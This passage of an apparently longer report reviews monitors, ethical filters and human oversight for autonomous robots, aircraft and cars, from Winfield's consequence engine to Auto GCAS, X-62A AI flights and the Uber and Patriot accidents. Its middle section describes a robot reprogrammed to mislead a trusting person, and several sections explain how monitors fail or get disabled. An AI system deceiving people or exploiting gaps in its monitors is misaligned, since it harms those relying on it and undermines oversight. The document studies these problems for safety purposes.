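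A legal check starts from a text, such as a statute or treaty. For a moral check, designers first have to choose the principles and then decide what the machine should do when two of them conflict. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* gives the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. Protecting her health conflicts with respecting her freedom to do as she likes at home. One of several possible responses is for the robot to check that she knows the risks and then leave her alone.

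### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the outcome for everyone involved. In their main example, a robot and a person are heading for a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

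| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine then applies a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, the robot goes right and bumps into the person, which an ordinary collision monitor would forbid.

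The rule contains moral choices that are easy to overlook. It puts the person absolutely first, so the robot would wreck itself to spare someone a light bump. But if the person will fall whatever the robot does, the outcomes for the person are equal, so the robot saves itself.

For the trials, a second robot stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead and could not sense the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. Instead of using the table, it added up scores that favoured moves towards the robot's goal and, when the other robot was in danger, moves towards that robot. When alone, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot was present, the first drove into its path every time, and the second robot's collision avoidance made the second robot turn away from the hole. Winfield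 and colleagues do not give the number of runs for these two trials.

The setting made the task much easier than a real rescue. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the researchers had programmed the position of the hole in advance, so the robot did not have to find the hole or track the other robot with its own sensors. The engine still had to predict whether either robot would fall in, but a laptop ran the simulations.

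### Two robots in danger

In a third trial, two robots playing people headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, explains from the videos that in the 14 failures the rescuer had time to save one robot, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

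This resembles the chattering of a monitor that alternates between two controllers. The engine rescored every move each half-second, and nothing committed the robot to the rescue it had begun. Winfield writes that the team deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two people to rescue, partly because ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason for not programming a preference for one person over another, but a weaker one for leaving out a rule to finish the rescue already under way, since such a rule favours nobody and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 runs.

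A later version has a rule of roughly this kind. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid robots, one of them again playing a person. The engine imposes an action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2, which prevents switching over trivial differences. In four experiments, the robot:

- avoided a dangerous place when nobody needed it to go there;
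- went there when the "person" ordered it to;
- blocked the "person" from going there;
- put off obeying an order until it had blocked the "person".

These experiments had only one "person" each, so they do not show whether the margin would have prevented the 14 failures.

### Turning an ethical robot against people

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrates this with a game in which one of two floor buttons brings a reward and the other a penalty. Only the robot knows which is which. It predicts which button the "person" is walking towards and compares five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

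The last step of the program turns the predicted outcomes into one score. The researchers changed a single line of code in that step and got three different robots:

| What the score counts | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The person's outcome | pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one |
| The robot's own outcome | went to the right button itself, whatever the person wanted |
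| The person's outcome with a minus sign | pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the right one |

The third robot gained nothing by misleading the person. It exploited the person's trust, because people in the simulation go wherever the robot points. Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each situation, enough to establish that the change works.

A health monitor would find nothing wrong with the aggressive robot, since its sensors, motors and predictions all work. A check for altered code could catch a hacker's changes, but not aggressive behaviour that the manufacturer programmed. Vanderelst and Winfield consider requiring each robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it can operate. They doubt that this would deter a determined designer, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. Their experiment cannot measure how likely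 such misuse is, and someone who wants a harmful robot can build one without any ethics software. But the prediction software is the difficult part to develop, and publishing it for good purposes also makes it available to people who would misuse it.

Researchers have since extended the engine. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists robots that use it for better safety and robots that imitate each other's goals. It also proposes that one robot could send another a simulated sequence of actions, as a kind of story, for the second to run in its own simulator. Earlier ethical layers could only judge the actions that the rest of the robot supplied. In 2019 Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield published a design for a layer that can also propose its own actions when the supplied ones are not good enough.

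### Proving that an agent follows its ranking

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave an agent an explicit ranking of principles instead of a single score, which hides how the designers weighed one harm against another. Their case study was an uncrewed aircraft in situations that its normal rules do not cover. A planning program proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. The agent then uses the ranking for that context to choose the least bad plan.

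Suppose the patrol aircraft's engine is failing. Its principles forbid hitting people, hitting other aircraft, damaging property and breaking the rules of the air, in that order of importance.

| Plan | Principle violated | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across other traffic's route to reach a runway | rules of the air | 1 |
| Land on a greenhouse | damage to property | 2 |
| Land on a crowded beach | harm to people | 3 |

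The agent heads for the runway. If the runway is out of reach, it chooses the greenhouse.

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove that, in every possible run of its program, the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". It may violate a principle only when it believes that every other available plan is worse.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to the consequence engine. Model checking needed a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot has a safe path to a person it believes is in danger, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen. They could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The result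 for the second person also depended on an incidental feature of the program, which always sent the robot to the same corner first.

Both proofs cover the agent's choice but not its inputs. If the camera misses the people on the beach, the beach plan carries no label and becomes the agent's first choice. If the planner never proposes the runway, the agent correctly picks the greenhouse from the plans it receives. If the ranking puts property above people, the proof still holds, because it shows only that the agent follows its ranking.

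A strict ranking also ignores quantity, so unless the labels include probabilities, a one-in-a-million risk to a person counts for more than the certain destruction of a village's only bridge. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how far such labels should record severity and uncertainty. More recent methods can express more. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies an uncrewed aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and accounts for changes in its surroundings, although someone still has to supply the classification.

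### Passing the decision to a person

A machine could avoid moral reasoning by recognising that a situation is morally sensitive and asking a person to decide. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strict version of this approach for armed forces. People would make every moral decision, defined as any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and machines would only be allowed to carry these decisions out.

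The line between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes its own is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the crew that launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain ship is a less clear case, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders.

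Recognising a sensitive situation is also a detection task, with false alarms and missed detections. If the patrol aircraft's camera misses the civilians near a vehicle, nothing prompts the aircraft to query its operator. Designers can make it send queries more often, but operators may come to ignore needless ones, as they do false alarms.

Some dilemmas are easy to recognise but hard to resolve. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's account of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of a small apartment building in Afghanistan. The soldiers did not know whether there were families inside. They could destroy the building from a distance, move in and target only the fighters, or withdraw. They had to weigh their own safety, the safety of possible civilians and the threat from the fighters, and the legal principles of distinction and proportionality offered little guidance. A machine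 that recognised this dilemma and handed over the decision would still leave a person to resolve it.

The person asked to decide needs enough time and information, and designers can test for both. Suppose the patrol aircraft sends a request to disable a boat that will reach a harbour in 90 seconds. In trials, operators take 20 seconds to read the request, 40 to find out what is around the boat and 45 to compare the alternatives. That adds up to 105 seconds, so the operator is nominally in control but cannot decide in time. If the second aircraft sends a request at the same moment, that request has to wait.

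Trainers can test the information operators receive by adding simulated requests in which the machine's recommendation is wrong. If operators approve 95% of the good recommendations and 90% of the bad ones, they are barely distinguishing between them, and asking for their approval adds little protection. They may lack a camera view they need, or they may trust the machine too much.

An operator who fails these tests may still take the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver has no fair chance to act and becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

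Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomous machines: radio links may fail, events may be too fast for people, and there may be too many machines to control individually. These conditions also make it harder to ask a person at the critical moment, so the remaining option is to decide beforehand, when there is more time to think but less information about what will happen. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes. The machine also needs an instruction for when nobody answers. Holding fire is the obvious choice for an attack on a vehicle, but it could kill the crew of a ship that the system is defending against missiles.

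### Measuring how hard a decision is

If designers could measure how morally difficult situations are, they could let machines handle the easy ones and reserve the hard ones for people. In 2024 the US military research agency DARPA launched Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme to develop such measurements. The programme, which does not build weapons, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a given autonomous system is to deal with it.

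DARPA announced seven contractors in December 2024, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. CoVar, another of the seven, planned to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts, and have a program calculate a difficulty rating from it. There appear to be no published results yet showing whether such ratings work.

One way to validate a rating would be to show the same scenarios to experienced officers. If the rating is valid, they should take longer over the scenarios with high ratings and disagree about them more. The rating should also respond to small details, since a slight change in context can completely change the moral assessment, as van Diggelen and colleagues point out. A scenario with one vehicle and an empty road may look easy until someone notices a child's bicycle nearby. Even a valid rating would not show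 which action is right, and officers with similar training may agree on a wrong answer.

### The "mechanical conscience"

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that applies many kinds of norm at once, such as safety, privacy and fairness. Each norm has a formula that is negative when the machine violates it, and more negative the worse the violation. The filter multiplies each violation by a weight and adds them up to get a total, *Ψ*. It then picks the command *u* that minimises

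(*u* − *u*₀)² + *η* × *Ψ*

where *u*₀ is the main controller's command and *η* sets the strength of the correction. The first term keeps the change small, as in the safety filters that use control barrier functions. Those filters treat the safety condition as a limit that the command must satisfy, whereas here a violation is only a cost.

Suppose a drone's controller plans to pass 10 metres from a bedroom window, and a privacy norm with a weight of 1 requires 30 metres. With *η* = 20, the total is lowest at 20 metres, so the drone still violates the norm. It complies only when *η* reaches 40. Because the filter adds all the norms together, a heavily weighted norm about completing the mission could also outweigh a lightly weighted one about privacy.

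Batzorig and colleagues prove three main propositions. The first is that *Ψ* is zero exactly when the machine satisfies every norm, which follows directly from the definition. The second is that a best command always exists, though it may still violate a norm. The third is that giving violations more weight never increases the expected total of violations. This third result holds for a controller that plans ahead perfectly, which the one-step filter does not do.

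They call the running total of violations "mechanical guilt". This has some value because many small violations can add up to a serious one, as when a drone films the same garden for two seconds on each of a hundred flights. But their formula can give later violations less weight than earlier ones. They also define their long-term goal, lasting trust between people and machines, as guilt that tends to zero. Guilt is a sum of numbers that are never negative, so it cannot shrink, and only a system that never commits a violation could reach this goal.

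In the main simulation, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own destinations. The researchers ran 200 episodes with each version of the filter. Without a filter, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that considered each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9%, while one that also considered pairs and the whole group reduced it to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The simulation shows that a group needs norms about how its members interact, but the only norm tested was keeping a minimum distance, which ordinary collision avoidance also covers. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they assume someone can specify the norms in advance, and that they have not compared the filter with rival methods or tried it on physical robots.

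### Whose values, and whether a filter can apply them

Lucas (2013), a philosopher of public policy, thinks much of this work is unnecessary. He considers debates about machines with a moral sense to be science fiction, and thinks engineers should build machines that are reliable, safe and lawful. The drone that films a drowning swimmer and flies on is a counterexample, since it could be reliable, safe and lawful. A defender of Lucas could reply that the specification should require drones to report people in distress, which takes no moral reasoning. But this approach only works for cases that somebody thinks of in advance.

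Someone also has to decide what goes into the specification. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) identifies three groups that each have their own reasons for wanting a machine to behave ethically: its designers, its users and society's regulators. The people the machine might hurt may not belong to any of these groups. One system, GenEth, learns from professional ethicists, who judge case by case which of two actions is better. Its developers propose validating such machines by comparing their choices with an ethicist's, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical* (2025) describes as an ethical Turing test. A machine that looks after patients could pass this test and still act against their wishes.

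Asking everyone affected can produce conflicting answers, though it seems fairer. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, yet preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that collecting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee a correct system, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. The best reply is that every machine embodies some choice of values anyway, and people can at least see and object to that choice when it is a written ranking, which they cannot do when it is hidden in a neural network's weights.

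The other dispute is whether a filter can exercise moral judgement. Charisi and colleagues point out that the meaning of an abstract principle depends on context, and that designers cannot consider every interpretation beforehand. A filter also works only on the options and labels it receives. The soldiers outside the apartment building might think of calling to the residents through a loudspeaker, but a filter given three other plans would only compare those three.

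Supporters can answer that a filter does not need good judgement to be useful. It could block a few actions that nearly everyone considers wrong and leave the rest to people, like the weapons that can only withhold fire. This argument is strong where doing nothing is harmless. But in the first example, three of the robot's four actions let the person fall into the hole. The fourth prevented the fall by colliding with the person, so a filter that blocked such collisions would have ruled out the rescue.

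## Flight tests and service records

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on fighter aircraft since 2014. Its only purpose is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which is an uncontroversial goal, unlike many moral principles proposed for machines. It usually overrides a human pilot instead of a computer, but the same design works for both. Its record is especially useful because it includes real emergencies in which a monitor with full authority acted.

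### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him to pull up, and his instructor radioed him three times. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

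Throughout a flight, the system repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the jet's position and motion from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path meets the buffered terrain, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the ground.

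Suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees and 800 feet per second, or about 475 knots. If the roll takes one second, the jet loses about 570 feet before it starts to pull up. It then follows an arc with a radius of about 5,000 feet and loses roughly another 1,450 feet. Over flat ground, the recovery therefore has to begin at least 2,000 feet up, and the jet would lose another 570 feet for each second of delay.

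### Why avoiding nuisance came first

An early intervention is safer but may interrupt a pilot who is about to pull up anyway. The designers measured how early an intervention was by its "time available", the number of seconds the system could wait before the recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

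In the example dive, the jet loses about 850 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the system has to act between about 2,850 and 2,000 feet. Acting higher than that may annoy the pilot, and acting lower is too late to prevent a crash. The safety buffer and any errors in the map, the measured position or the predicted path all have to fit within those 850 feet.

The designers ranked preventing collisions last of three priorities. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements under each:

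| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | Do not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting system has failed |
| 2. Do not interfere | Do not act during landings; let the pilot switch the system off |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its buffer |

This order was critical to pilots' acceptance, according to Hobbs and colleagues, though it looks odd for a safety system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision is imminent, would probably make pilots turn the system off. Suppose a sensitive version could prevent 99% of ground collisions, but a third of pilots switched it off. It would prevent about 66% across the fleet, so a version that could prevent only 90% would do better if everyone left it on.

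Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. The recovery resembles what they learn in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system more favourably.

### From prototype to service

Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory conceived Auto GCAS in the 1980s and had it working by the early 1990s. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, the programme then stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked the flying hours needed to turn accident counts into rates. Once he added them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

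The laboratory's flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. That is about 16 per flight, so the testers were deliberately provoking the monitor. This gave them far more evidence about its recoveries than waiting for pilots to make mistakes would have. But a test pilot who plans a dive expects it and can abort it, so the tests could not fully reproduce the surprise of a real emergency.

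The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and had installed it on more than 600 by 2016. The F-35 followed in 2019. Israel will also fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### What the count of saves can show

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest count from the Air Force. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. In 2016, when the system had four saves, the Air Force expected it to save 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, a number the official count has already passed.

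Someone has to judge what would have happened without the system in each case. The answer is fairly clear for the Arizona student, who Shapiro reports was less than four seconds from death. In other cases, the pilot might have pulled up just in time. The 1.5-second rule makes such cases less likely, because the system is supposed to wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

The count of saves also leaves out failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. Eleven saves would fit that claim if no equipped jet had flown into the ground, but if three had, the success rate would be about 79%.

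A better test would use the denominators that Mapes looked for. Analysts could compare ground collisions per 100,000 flying hours in jets with and without the system, allowing for differences in their missions and pilots. They would also need to count false fly-ups and flights with the system switched off. The jets record data about every activation, so analysts should at least be able to count the false fly-ups.

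The usual figures are that ground collisions account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Lockheed Martin gives the same percentages in a text that still describes the 2019 introduction of Auto GCAS on the F-35 as a plan. If Auto GCAS works well, the 75% should have fallen as more jets received it, so the repeated figure is probably weak evidence of its effect.

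A rescue is also easier to count than an accident prevented earlier. Nobody records a save when better training keeps a pilot out of a dangerous dive, or when a pilot pulls up after an Auto GCAS warning. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. That was a strong reason to install it, but the count of saves cannot show whether spending the same money on training would have prevented more crashes.

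### Crashes it did not prevent

Some of the aircraft that crashed had not yet received the system. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea while Taiwan was still waiting for Auto GCAS. Whether the system would have saved the jet depends on why it crashed. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) explains that Taiwan's F-16Vs have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must first convert to a partly digital design. Completion has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028.

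Two American F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, when the Auto GCAS retrofit had just begun, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The second pilot became disoriented while approaching a base to land. Auto GCAS might not have protected him, because the system must not act during landings. The designers accepted this gap because a monitor that mistook runways for obstacles would make normal flying impossible.

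A monitor can also fail when it loses the information it needs. In December 2020 Captain Durwood Jones died when his F-16 crashed in a Michigan forest at night. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* reports that his satellite navigation degraded shortly after take-off and that he tried to realign his navigation system in flight. The crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the jet had the system and the system should have acted. But bad navigation data can endanger the pilot and disable the monitor at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure.

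The designers had a good reason to disable the monitor in such conditions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes Auto GCAS register an upright jet as upside down. The system might then roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling the system avoids that danger, but the pilot needs to know the protection is gone.

### Why other hazards are harder

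Auto GCAS has an unusually simple task because the ground stays still, engineers can map it in advance, and the same manoeuvre works in most dives. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move and may turn unexpectedly. The related Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System considers nine manoeuvres instead of one.

The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence that automatic recovery works when the danger is physical and measurable. It is very weak evidence that software could judge whether an attack is legal or moral, because such a check lacks even an agreed definition of the hazard.

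### AI agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. The Air Force and DARPA used it to test AI agents in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in less than a year. The AI first flew defensive manoeuvres, then attacked nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour.

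Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, but Kohler stated that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, though the statement does not include an intervention rate for the whole programme.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so much of the evidence concerns earlier versions of the software. Such changes are normal in research, and the team demonstrated that it could test learned software in a real aircraft. However, the flights cannot establish how often a finished version would need a pilot to intervene.

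The flight tests also do not show that a pilot could always intervene in time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two jets' closing speed, they would close a gap of 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot would have to recognise a bad manoeuvre well before that. Test pilots on a short flight expect trouble and watch for it, whereas an operator on a long patrol may not.

When a dogfight is uneventful, the safety pilots have nothing to correct, so the flight is mainly evidence about the AI. The Auto GCAS tests produced 1,670 fly-ups, which were evidence about the monitor itself. To test the safety pilots as monitors, the researchers would need to introduce planned faults into the AI at a safe height and distance and measure how quickly the pilots disconnected it.

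X-62A flights in 2026 have extended the tests to missile evasion and interception. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target and intercept it. This programme, called HAVE HEAT, made the agent depend on a sensor that could give it misleading data.

A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested an agent from an outside developer and improved rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. These limits might include a minimum height or the edge of the test area. With such rules, the safety pilot no longer has to catch every breach alone. The rules also make it easier to try software from several developers, because each new agent has to stay within the same limits.

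Kohler's account of these flights omits the number of interventions and attempted breaches. If the agent never approached a limit, the flights showed only that the rules did not interfere with its flying. Missile evasion would be a more demanding test because it gives an agent a reason to fly as low and turn as hard as it can. The height limit should take priority over evading a simulated missile, but in combat an absolute limit could keep the aircraft in the missile's path.

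### A watchdog for uncrewed test aircraft

Uncrewed test aircraft have no safety pilot aboard, and an operator on the ground may lose the radio link. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed a software watchdog for testing these aircraft, called TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments). It sits between the experimental software and the autopilot and normally passes the software's commands through. If the aircraft breaks a test limit, TACE disconnects the experimental software and directs the autopilot to fly somewhere safe.

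TACE can also supply the experimental software with simulated aircraft and threats. A drone can then dodge a simulated aircraft in an empty sky, so a mistake does not cause a collision. The watchdog still has to check the drone's real position against the limits, or it might keep the simulated flight within them while the real aircraft left the test area.

Suppose a drone flies straight towards the boundary at 50 metres per second. If TACE takes one second to detect the problem and take over, the drone covers 50 metres. Turning away at a bank angle of 45 degrees takes about another 255 metres. The limit at which TACE acts therefore has to be at least 305 metres before the boundary, and further away if there is a tailwind.

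The test team can add a generous margin because a needless takeover wastes only a few minutes of testing. A needless Auto GCAS fly-up could spoil a combat manoeuvre and lead the pilot to switch the system off, so a watchdog that works well on a test range may intervene too often for a real mission. TACE relies on the autopilot to carry out the escape, so it cannot protect the aircraft if the autopilot has failed.

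### NASA's independent monitors for small drones

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia separated the monitor from the aircraft more fully with Safeguard, a small device that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. Safeguard determines the drone's position without relying on the autopilot and can cut power to the motors if the drone is about to leave the area. Cutting power works even if the autopilot ignores commands, but it makes the drone fall.

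Safeguard has to predict where the drone would land if its power were cut. A drone takes about 4.5 seconds to fall 100 metres, ignoring air resistance. At 15 metres per second, it would travel 68 metres forward in that time, so Safeguard has to cut the power at least that far before the boundary. A false trigger could destroy the drone or injure someone below, so flight tests of such a device need to include conditions that disturb satellite navigation, such as flying near tall buildings.

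A crash in a crowded street is much worse than one in a field, but a boundary doesn't reflect that difference when both places are inside it. NASA researchers have therefore also flown small drones with software that estimates the risk to people on the ground during the flight. The estimate is based on the drone's condition, where it might come down, and how many people are likely to be there.

Suppose a drone has a one-in-100,000 chance of falling in the next minute, and a fall would hit 0.01 people on average. The expected number of people hit is one in 10 million. If a motor overheats and the chance of falling rises to one in 1,000, that number becomes 100 times greater. Flying over fields with a hundredth as many people would bring it back to the original level, although the drone would still be just as likely to fall.

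The monitor's risk estimate lets a drone respond before anything has failed, and choose between continuing, changing its route and landing. But flight tests can check only part of the estimate. Researchers can simulate an overheating motor and test whether the monitor responds in time, but they can't check the predicted number of injuries because that would mean crashing drones into crowds. If the monitor uses average population figures, it may also send the drone over a field that is usually empty but is hosting a village fair that day.

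## What accident investigations found about monitors

Accident investigators can reconstruct what a monitor detected and how people responded in failures too dangerous for researchers to stage. The five cases in this section involve an air-defence system, a test car, an airliner, a fleet of driverless taxis and a large group of software agents. The evidence is uneven. Independent agencies investigated the test car and the airliner, but most of what is known about the monitoring of the software agents comes from the company that ran them.

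### Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them and identifies which ones to shoot down. The crew is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also tracked another American fighter by mistake, and that the fighter bombed a radar in response. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so friendly aircraft were two of eleven targets, or 18%, a share of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

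The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when the software classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident, as described by The Register (2004), investigators considered the classification criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. A jet descending towards its base could meet these criteria.

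The next safeguard was "identification friend or foe", a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. An enemy missile wouldn't have answered either, so the lack of an answer seemed to confirm that the jet was a missile. The crew also lacked communications equipment that could have given them a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the investigators, if the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

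The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it found that the batteries had too much autonomy, identification worked poorly, and the system couldn't combine its radar data with that of other sensors. The board wanted operators to play a greater part in choosing targets, which would help only if they had the skills and information to disagree with the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

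The Army was reportedly speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system for locating friendly forces. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was puzzled that the long-standing identification problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had two monitors: its own collision software and a human operator in the driver's seat.

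The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 19 m/s, the car was then more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in under 30 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, as if she had only just appeared. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

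The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It then delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed from 19 m/s to about 7 m/s.

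Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, which could have served as an independent backup. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because, as Streetsblog USA reports, it was incompatible with Uber's driving system at the time. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

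The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for having no adequate defence against automation complacency. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings, so effectively nobody was monitoring her.

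After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in the car. It also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but engineers can usually write software to prevent a specific crash once they know its details. The NTSB recommended requiring companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety regulator, quotes this recommendation in its reply.

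### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two pilots flew the 737 MAX, so it was not autonomous, but it contained a monitor that could overrule them. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tracked the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle became too large, a wing could stall and lose lift, so MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

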